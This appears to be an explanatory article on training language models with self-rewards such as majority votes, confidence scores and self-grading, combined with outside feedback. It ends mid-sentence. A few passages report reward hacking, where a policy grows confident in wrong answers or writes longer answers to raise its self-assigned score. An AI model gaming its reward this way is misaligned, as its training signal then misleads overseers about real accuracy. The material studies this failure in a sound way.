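# Training language models on their own rewards combined with outside feedback

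## What a self-rewarding language model is and how its training loop works

A self-rewarding language model learns partly from scores it produces itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to every possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, a scorer gives each one a number called a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and a complete answer sampled from it a rollout. A self-reward comes from the policy's own outputs, probabilities or judgements, while an outside reward comes from a source the policy does not control: an answer key, a program, a person or another model.

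A language model can be rewarded on its own outputs in several ways. The majority-vote reward samples many answers to a question from the policy and rewards the most common one. Other self-rewards favor answers to which the policy gives high probability, use the policy as a judge of its own writing, or add a bonus for answers unlike its usual ones. None of these scores provides independent evidence that an answer is right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards for agreement and confidence, without any correct answers, and performance rose and then fell with every method. That is the main reason for combining self-rewards with outside ones. There is no standard method or agreed name for this combination, but the existing methods share a training loop and differ in the rewards they use.

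### Why train a model on its own scores

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models depends on tasks whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or runs generated code against tests, so nobody has to read the rollout. According to He et al., this method underlies the 2025 reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series.

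Although the scoring is automatic, every new task still needs its own answer, test or preference, and in expert fields these are expensive to produce (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists preference data, expert annotations and step-by-step reasoning traces among the high-cost signals in short supply.

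Yang, Fu and colleagues note that once a task approaches or exceeds expert level, the people who check the answers may need a model's help to find the errors. In fields with tasks this hard, He and colleagues expect reliable answers to become increasingly infeasible to obtain.

Lower cost is a stronger argument for self-reward than the difficulty of checking answers to hard problems. An answer can be easy to check even when the problem is hard to solve. For example, a proof checker can verify a proof that few people could have written. Where checking is impossible, nobody can tell whether the self-reward is right. Self-reward therefore makes most sense as a way to combine a limited supply of checked answers with a much larger set of unchecked problems. People still choose the prompts, write any grading instructions and decide what counts as success.

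### One training step

A prompt might ask for a whole number. The policy samples four rollouts, which end in 12, 12, 15 and 7, and a scorer gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The update uses each rollout's advantage, which is how much better the rollout did than expected on this prompt, because a raw reward of 1 means little on a question that the policy always gets right.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), commonly trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is often about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops it and uses the average reward of the group instead. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

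$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the example, the mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Those exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of answers, which gives the figures above. Code that divides by one less than that number gives about ±0.87, with the same signs and order. The formula is undefined when all rewards are equal, because the standard deviation is then zero. *OR Else* (2026) includes a small positive constant to prevent the division by zero, so every advantage is zero and the rewards on that prompt have no effect on the policy. With a majority-vote reward, this happens whenever all the rollouts agree, even if they are wrong.

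Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on prompts that the policy answers nearly always right or nearly always wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A lone reward of 1 among four rollouts gives an advantage of +1.73, and a lone 1 among sixteen gives +3.87. This pushes the policy strongly toward a rare success if the 1 came from the answer key, but just as strongly toward an error if an unreliable self-scorer gave the 1 by mistake.

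Next comes the update. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a sound step inside a wrong solution goes down along with the rest. For each token the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollouts. The clip removes the incentive to move $\rho$ far from 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective after a 20 percent increase, as does lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage after a 20 percent decrease.

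The last term limits drift over the whole run. $D$ estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Some recipes omit the term, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on mathematics problems and scores answers with a rule-based verifier. Omitting it is riskier with self-rewards, because a policy that scores itself changes its scorer with every update, whereas an answer key stays fixed. The reference model may then be the only fixed part of the process. Even so, the penalty only keeps the policy near its starting point, so it cannot correct errors the policy had at the start.

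None of these formulas depends on where the rewards came from. According to Yang, Fu and colleagues, the reward source defines what counts as good, and the optimiser determines how far the policy moves. This separation makes self-reward easy to try, since a trainer can replace the answer key with a majority vote and leave the rest of the code alone. It also makes self-reward dangerous. Suppose the correct answer in the example was 15.

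| Final answer | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Answer-key reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under majority voting, 12 becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that counts as correct because the model gave it most often. The update then makes 12 more likely and the correct answer less likely, so the wrong majority will probably be larger the next time this prompt is used.

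### Training on chosen and rejected answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar effect without using advantages. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured against a reference model, which again limits drift. The pairs can come from people, a separate judge or the policy itself. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) pairs the answers that the model grades highest and lowest.

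DPO is stable and takes little compute, but Pan, Liang and Lin observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that it relies on fixed preference pairs, which do not adapt as the model changes. Self-rewarding versions avoid this by training in rounds. In the loop that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the current model scores answers by the likelihood it gives them, DPO produces an improved model, and that model becomes the reference for the next round. Each round changes the model only slightly, but nothing in the loop limits how far it can move from the original model over many rounds.

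### Two meanings of "intrinsic reward"

Papers on self-reward often call it intrinsic reward, a term with an older and nearly opposite meaning. Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, such as working for a prize, from intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces attempts to give machines something like intrinsic motivation back to Lenat's 1976 AM program, which used hand-written definitions of interestingness to direct its search. Sutton's 1991 "exploration bonus" is another early example. Barto starts from the premise that a learning algorithm works the same way with either kind of reward, so the problem is to design the reward.

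The modern curiosity reward is a reward for surprise. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, dates his first version to 1990. The agent had a model that predicted what would happen next, and its reward grew with the prediction error. Because noise is always surprising, his 1991 version instead rewarded expected improvement in prediction. He illustrates the difference with a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box holds white noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress comes to open the next red box, while one rewarded only for error could stay with the blue boxes indefinitely.

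Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, went back to prediction error, because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. To deal with noise they changed what the agent had to predict. They trained a network to infer which action the agent had taken from the situations before and after it, so the network had no incentive to encode things unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in the wind. The curiosity reward was the squared error in predicting the next situation in that network's terms, multiplied by a scaling factor:

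$$r^{\text{curiosity}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the network's description of the next situation and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction of it. The agent maximised the sum of this reward and the ordinary one. The ordinary reward was often no help early on. In one task, set in a maze from the game Doom, the agent got +1 for finding a vest and zero for everything else, over as many as 2,100 time steps. With curiosity as its only reward, an agent crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

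In work on language models, "intrinsic" rewards are more often rewards for confidence than for novelty. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that the two can push a model in opposite directions, since confidence rewards concentrate probability on familiar answers and novelty rewards spread it to unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues find that the term "intrinsic motivation" covers both approaches. Some researchers hold that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and should become more certain, while others hold that growing certainty makes it stop searching too early.

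Suppose the policy gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1. A common confidence reward is the logarithm of the probability, which is −0.11 for the first answer and −2.30 for the second, so training favours the answer that was already more likely. The simplest curiosity reward, a surprise bonus, is the same number with its sign reversed, so it favours the unlikely answer by the same amount. If the two rewards are added with equal weights, they cancel. Neither contains any information about which answer is correct. A confidence reward helps when the policy's most likely answers are mostly right, while a curiosity reward can help when the policy rarely produces the right answer, provided that something outside the policy can recognise it.

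### What "adaptive" means

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum of the self-reward, the outside reward and perhaps a curiosity reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that most methods that add such bonuses use fixed settings, which may not suit other tasks or later stages of training.

Here, a combination of self-reward and outside feedback is adaptive if part of it changes during training according to the self-reward's measured reliability, meaning how well it has recently matched an outside check. The trainer can give the self-reward less weight as its errors increase, change which problems to obtain correct answers for, or retrain or replace the judge.

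Many methods change during training without meeting that standard. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) adds a model's step-by-step assessment of its own progress to the reward from its environment. The weight on this assessment follows a schedule based on the stage of training, regardless of whether the assessments are accurate. The method relies on a stronger policy giving better assessments, which then strengthen the policy further. If the assessments are wrong, the same feedback can make both worse. Meta-Rewarding, another method in the survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues, does update the judge by having a further judge compare its verdicts, but improvement is still measured by a model's judgement rather than an outside check. DACE, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe, comes closer to the standard because it rewards certainty on easy problems and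 penalises it on hard ones, where confidence is less likely to be justified.

Whoever builds such a system has five things to settle, roughly in this order:

1. The prompts on which the policy will practise. They need to be hard enough for its rollouts to differ, because a group with identical rewards produces no advantages.
2. A self-scorer, together with evidence that its scores track correctness on those prompts.
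3. An outside source, and a way to decide which prompts it will cover when it cannot cover them all.
4. A rule for combining the rewards, including any curiosity reward, and for changing the weights if the setup is to be adaptive.
5. A held-out test with trusted answers, kept apart from both the training and the choice of weights. The training reward cannot do this job, because a policy that grows more certain of its mistakes can earn more self-reward while its accuracy falls.

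## Rewarding agreement and confidence

A trainer can compute two kinds of self-reward without an answer key or a judge. One rewards agreement among rollouts for the same prompt. The other rewards confidence, measured from the probabilities the policy assigned to the tokens of each rollout. Both sharpen the policy, which means they raise the probability of the answers it was already most likely to give. Only the agreement reward requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

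### Majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on benchmark questions without using the answers. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each rollout and rewards the most common one:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer in the group} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose eight rollouts for a mathematics problem give the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which gives the advantages in the third column below. The fourth column is for a softer version of the vote, described later in this section.

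| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority vote | Share of the group | Answer key, if 15 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.76 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.07 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.68 | −0.58 |

The vote and the answer key give identical advantages if 12 is correct, but if 15 is correct, the vote gives seven of the eight rollouts advantages with the wrong sign.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error of a small sample from the error of a policy whose most likely answer is wrong. More rollouts reduce only the first. If a policy gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote among nine rollouts is right 73 percent of the time, and a vote among 65 is right about 95 percent of the time. If the policy is right only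 40 percent of the time, the same increase in rollouts cuts the vote's accuracy from 27 percent to about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that this second error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside source by checking answers with a tool.

### What the TTRL experiments found

Zuo and colleagues drew 64 rollouts per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. They trained the model separately on each benchmark and tested it on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. It rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on the 500 problems of MATH-500, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained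 less, from 4.6 to 10.0 percent on AIME and from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500.

The policy became more accurate than its first votes. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers after training was more than 20 points higher than that of the untrained model's 16-rollout vote. This is possible because each update changes the policy that generates the answers for the next vote. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a run trained on the true answers to the same questions.

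Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish answers and present them properly, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3 percent of the medium ones. A model that lacked only mathematical knowledge should not do worse on the easiest problems. Its answers to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2 percent of the easiest problems, with answers averaging 624 tokens. The gain shrank from about 45 percentage points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge.

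Zuo and colleagues also explain why the method works on AIME, where only 37 percent of the initial pseudo-labels were correct. They attribute this to the individual rewards, 92 percent of which were still correct. The untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

That figure makes the reward look safer than it is. Suppose that in a group of 64 rollouts, ten give the same wrong answer, two give the correct answer, and 52 give other wrong answers that each appear only a few times. The vote gives the right reward to those 52 rollouts, or 81 percent of the group. But the ten rollouts with the most common wrong answer each get an advantage of +2.32, while the two correct rollouts each get −0.43, so the update directly promotes only a wrong answer. In the eight-rollout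 example, most of the wrong answers are the same, and if 15 is correct, only the rollout ending in 9 receives the right reward.

### Votes across wordings and meanings

A policy may make a mistake because of how a question is worded. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, therefore sample one group of rollouts for the original question and another for a rephrased version. The vote on each version supplies the pseudo-label for the other:

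$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \mathrm{maj}(a'_1,\dots,a'_G)], \qquad r'_i = \mathbf{1}[a'_i = \mathrm{maj}(a_1,\dots,a_G)]$$

Here $a'_i$ is an answer to the rephrased question, $\mathrm{maj}$ picks the most common answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The reward favours answers that stay the same when the question is reworded. If most rollouts for the rephrased question also end in 12, the advantages in the example stay the same. If most end in 15, the two original rollouts that end in 15 get +1.73, as they would from a correct answer key, but the rollouts for the rephrased question are rewarded for ending in 12. The method makes it harder for the policy to settle on an answer that depends on wording, but it provides no way to determine which wording led to the right answer.

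Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained several models on MATH, a set of 7,500 competition problems, and tested them on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 81.2 percent with cross-labelling, 79.8 percent with an ordinary vote and 82.6 percent with the answer key. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 50.2, 46.8 and 47.0 percent, respectively. Part of the gain from cross-labelling came from having twice as many questions. An ordinary vote on both the original and rephrased questions reached 80.2 percent with the Qwen model and 48.0 percent with the Llama model. The method also had outside help from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the rephrased questions.

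Training with cross-labelling collapsed on another training set, DAPO-14k, but a second version of Co-rewarding stayed stable on both sets. This version takes the vote from a teacher whose weights are a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights, so a sudden change in the policy does not immediately change the pseudo-labels.

Matching final answers exactly fails when the same answer can take many forms. Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, groups answers by meaning and rewards each rollout by the size of its group:

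$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of rollouts whose answer means the same as } a_i}{G}$$

In the example, the rewards are 0.625 for 12, 0.25 for 15 and 0.125 for 9, which give the fourth column of the table above. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the majority vote for discarding everything except the winning answer. EMPO keeps more of that information, but it still ranks answers by popularity, so a correct minority answer gets a lower reward than the most common answer.

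EMPO also skips questions on which the answers are too scattered or too uniform. It measures the spread by semantic entropy, $H = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j$, where $q_j$ is the share of rollouts in meaning group $j$. The entropy is 0 when all rollouts agree, 0.90 in the example, and 2.08 when eight rollouts give eight different answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that a vote with weak consensus can amplify noise, and accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict criteria.

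For mathematics, Zhang, Wu and colleagues used pattern-matching rules to form the groups. Training on 20,000 problems without answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score across five benchmarks from 30.7 to 48.1 percent. Training with an answer key raised it to 46.8 percent. Before training, the model scored 64.8 percent on MATH in their tests, while Zuo and colleagues measured 46.7 percent on MATH-500. The two teams used different prompts and sampling methods, which is a reason to compare a trained model with a well-prompted baseline.

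For questions from physics, economics and other fields, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters decided whether two final answers meant the same thing. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 32.1 to 50.1 percent. Training with reference answers raised it to 54.5 percent. Showing the untrained model five worked examples raised its score to 46.8 percent, so most of the improvement was available without training.

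### Three measures of confidence

Confidence rewards score each rollout separately, without comparing answers. Let $y_t$ be the token at position $t$ of a rollout with $T$ tokens, $p_t$ the policy's probabilities at that position, and $V$ the vocabulary size.

Sequence probability is the chance that the policy would produce exactly this rollout:

$$r = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by at most 1. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token answer scores 0.37 and a 200-token answer scores 0.13. The average log-probability, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$, removes that penalty but lets the policy raise its score by adding predictable text. He et al. list this average as "trajectory-level entropy", although it uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

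Token entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The reward is its negative:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

This favours rollouts in which the policy had few plausible choices at each step.

Self-certainty measures how far the same probabilities are from uniform:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

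where $U$ gives every token a probability of $1/V$. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, including those the policy would almost never choose, so self-certainty favours rollouts in which the policy firmly rules out most alternatives.

Entropy and self-certainty can differ on which of two predictions is more confident. Suppose that, over a vocabulary of four tokens, one prediction gives probabilities of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, and another gives 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001. Entropy is 0.40 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so a reward for low entropy is higher for the first. Self-certainty is 1.27 for the first and 2.42 for the second, so a self-certainty reward is higher for the second, even though the policy splits almost all of its probability evenly between two tokens.

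Confidence rewards depend on more than the final answer, so the eight-rollout example does not list them. Two rollouts that both end in 12 can get different scores, and a confidently written rollout ending in 15 can score higher than both. Confidence rewards almost never tie, so they still produce nonzero advantages when all eight rollouts give the same answer, unlike a majority vote.

### Intuitor and later tests

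In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH problems, with seven rollouts per problem. For comparison, they ran the same training with rewards from an answer key and with rewards from a vote. The tests included GSM8K (grade-school word problems), LiveCodeBench (writing programs) and CRUXEval (predicting a program's output).

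| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on self-certainty came close to training on the answer key in mathematics and did better on code, which was not part of the training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole rollout, rather than just its ending, produces skills that transfer better. But the original recipe failed from the start on larger models, and they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and draw sixteen rollouts per problem to make it work.

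Later experiments generally confirmed the early gains on mathematics. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the majority vote as the reward at first matched or beat using an answer key on three competition benchmarks, but performance then declined. Of the five self-rewards they compared, self-certainty and the majority vote degraded most slowly.

Results with self-certainty depend heavily on the model and the data. In tests by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH with this reward raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 72.4 to 80.2 percent. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, accuracy fell from 71.2 to 68.4 percent, while training with an answer key instead raised it to 83.6 percent.

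The advantage on code is less certain. Zhao, Kang and colleagues found almost no difference on LiveCodeBench with Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 19.0 percent when trained with self-certainty and 20.0 percent with the answer key. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, also trained that model on MATH and got 19.8 percent with self-certainty but only 7.4 percent with the answer key. With Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found the answer key ahead by 30.5 to 27.2 percent. Because the answer-key scores for Qwen2.5-7B differ so much between studies, the original advantage may come as much from the set-up as from the reward.

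In the longer run by Wen and colleagues, the current policy computed self-certainty, and accuracy drifted down late in training. The rollouts with the highest self-certainty also became less accurate. This contradicts Zhao, Kang and colleagues, who had reported that self-certainty resists reward hacking as long as the current policy, rather than a frozen copy, computes it.

### The gradient-norm reward

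Wen and colleagues propose a different signal, which they call VIGOR. For each rollout they compute the gradient that training would use to make that rollout more likely, and they reward rollouts for which this gradient is small:

$$S_i = -\sqrt{T_i}\;\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i \big\rVert_2, \qquad r_i = \frac{2\,\mathrm{rank}_i}{G-1} - 1$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_i$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in rollout $i$, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens. The gradient of an average tends to shrink as an answer gets longer, and the square root corrects for this. Without this correction, the score of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K fell from 81.8 percent to 0.08 percent. The ranks run from 0 for the lowest $S_i$ to $G-1$ for the highest, so the rewards always run from −1 to +1. In a group of eight, the best and worst rollouts therefore get advantages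 of +1.53 and −1.53, even if their gradients barely differ.

The reward favours rollouts that the current policy already fits well. It is closely related to confidence, because a token's contribution to the gradient at the model's output shrinks toward zero as its probability approaches 1. Wen and colleagues compared the ranking with correctness in only one run, where it was somewhat informative. Ten steps into training Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, 70.5 percent of the top-ranked rollouts were correct, compared with 52.7 percent of the bottom-ranked ones, but this gap halved over the next ten steps.

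On Qwen2.5-7B, VIGOR averaged 69.8 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.5 percent for self-certainty and 67.1 percent for the answer key. Most of its lead over self-certainty came from AMC, and the two tied on MATH-500. When Wen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems instead, self-certainty averaged 25.4 percent on code, compared with 23.6 percent for VIGOR.

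### Choosing a signal

| Signal | What it needs | Extra work | Where it has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A short answer that a program can extract | None if the training rollouts vote | Mathematics |
| Co-rewarding | Short answers, plus rephrased questions or a teacher | A second group of rollouts | Mathematics |
| EMPO | A test of whether two answers mean the same | A small comparison model outside mathematics | Mathematics, short factual answers |
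| Sequence probability | Probabilities of the sampled tokens | Very little | Mathematics, with poor stability |
| Token entropy, self-certainty | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | No extra rollouts | Mathematics and code |
| Gradient norm | The model's gradients | A gradient calculation for each rollout | Mathematics and code |

Majority voting is a sensible first choice for mathematics with short final answers because it is simple and anyone can inspect the pseudo-labels. GRPO already samples a group of rollouts, so taking a vote among them adds almost no computation. TTRL draws 64 rollouts for the vote and trains on 32 of them, so it generates twice as many as the update uses. The extra rollouts make sense when the most likely answer is usually right but only narrowly ahead.

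Confidence rewards need no extra rollouts, but they can still lengthen training. When Wen and colleagues trained for 66 steps on the same hardware, it took 2 hours 34 minutes with the answer key, 3 hours 58 minutes with self-certainty and about 3 hours 35 minutes with VIGOR. Unlike VIGOR, self-certainty doesn't need a gradient to compute its score, but it took longer, probably because it led the model to write much longer answers.

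Ordinary voting rarely works for programs, because two correct programs can have entirely different text. Confidence rewards avoid that problem, but training with them on code has shown no clear benefit over training with them on mathematics. Intuitor scored 15.3 percent on LiveCodeBench after either kind of training, and in tests by Wen and colleagues, both self-certainty and VIGOR did better on code after training on mathematics than after training on code. A better reward than voting or confidence is usually available for code, since running a program against even a few tests gives an outside reward.

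Confidence is a still weaker guide for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be confident about the tokens of a calculation while it is unsure of the step as a whole. The researchers used self-certainty to pick one of 64 attempts, without any training. On a benchmark of agent tasks, this lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 25.9 percent for an average attempt to 18.0 percent, and raised that of the larger GPT-OSS-120B slightly, from 54.9 to 57.0 percent.

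Voting cannot score essays, advice and other long free text, because they have no matching answers to count, and EMPO compares only final answers. Confidence rewards can score any text, but there is little evidence that they improve long free text. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, Intuitor raised the share of Qwen2.5-3B's responses that a GPT-4.1 judge preferred from 3.7 to 7.1 percent. Training the same model on mathematics with an answer key raised it to 6.9 percent, so most of that gain did not depend on rewarding confidence.

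## Having the model grade open-ended answers, with human feedback as the reference

For essays, plans and advice, the policy usually produces its own reward by scoring its answer according to grading instructions, acting as its own judge. The score can cover qualities that voting and confidence don't measure, such as relevance and clarity. But the judge has the same gaps in knowledge as the policy, and if its grades favour long answers, training will make the answers longer. Human feedback can train the judge to recognise good answers and later show whether its grades still match people's opinions.

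### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Meta's Llama 2 70B both to answer requests and to grade its own answers. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The base model learns from human data: 3,200 highly ranked replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and 1,630 examples of grading.
2. A separate model, which stays fixed, writes new prompts in the style of a few examples.
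3. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
4. The policy grades every answer out of 5, three times, and the average becomes the answer's score. The instructions add a point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for a useful basic answer, for clear organisation and for expert quality.
5. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. If the scores are equal, the prompt drops out.
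6. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy goes through steps 2 to 5 again.

Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no written grades, so a model trained on the replies wrote the justifications and scores for the grading examples in the first step. The researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

Suppose the four answers to a prompt have average scores of 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 2.67. If the judge had given every answer half a point more, the first and last would still form the pair. Grading every answer too generously therefore does no harm in this loop, but consistently preferring the wrong kind of answer does.

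Yuan and colleagues count the training on human data as the first iteration, so their three iterations include only two rounds of self-grading. They tested each model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. They also used human rankings kept out of training to measure how often the model's grades put two answers in the same order as people did.

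| Iteration | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human data only) | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| 2 | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

In early 2024 this was enough to pass Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the same leaderboard, though all these models are now far out of date. The answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain, since model judges tend to favour longer answers. In blind comparisons on 50 requests, the raters, who were the researchers themselves, also saw a growing advantage over a model trained only on the human replies.

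The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning. Over the two rounds of self-grading, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on GSM8K and from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

Most of the judge's accuracy came from human input. Before the model saw any grading examples, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1 percent. The examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-grading added only 3.0. The wording of the instructions mattered more. With a different five-point scale, which described each grade as a quality level instead of adding up points, agreement before the grading examples was 26.6 percent. A less visible outside influence was Claude 2, which compared successive versions of the model to decide when to stop each round.

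### Improving the judge

This loop directly trains the model only to answer, so any improvement in its grading is a side effect. The grades may stop being useful once the model's answers become hard to tell apart. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step in which the model judges its own judgements.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it the same kind of grading examples. In each round the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer eleven times. To train the judge, for each prompt they selected the answer whose eleven grades varied most. The model then compared its written judgements of that answer in pairs, in both orders, to decide which had applied the grading instructions more accurately. A rating system similar to the one for chess players turned the results into scores, and the highest- and lowest-scoring judgements became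 a DPO pair.

The method also limits length by choosing the shortest answer whose score is close to the highest and rejecting the longest answer whose score is close to the lowest. If the scores run from 2.6 to 4.6 and "close" means within a fifth of that range, the method chooses the shortest answer that scores at least 4.2 and rejects the longest that scores at most 3.0.

After four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no training of the judge reached 35.5 percent. The model's lead over this baseline was 0.9 points after the first round, then 2.3, 0.6 and 4.0. The judge was trained only in the first two rounds, so the largest difference appeared two rounds after that training had stopped. Comparing judgements by the same model can catch careless grading, but not a mistake that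 the model makes every time.

*CREAM* (2024) deals with unreliable preferences by giving them less influence. It compares the current model's ranking of answers with the ranking from an earlier round, and the less they agree, the less the new preferences count. Its main version uses probabilities instead of written grades. The score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

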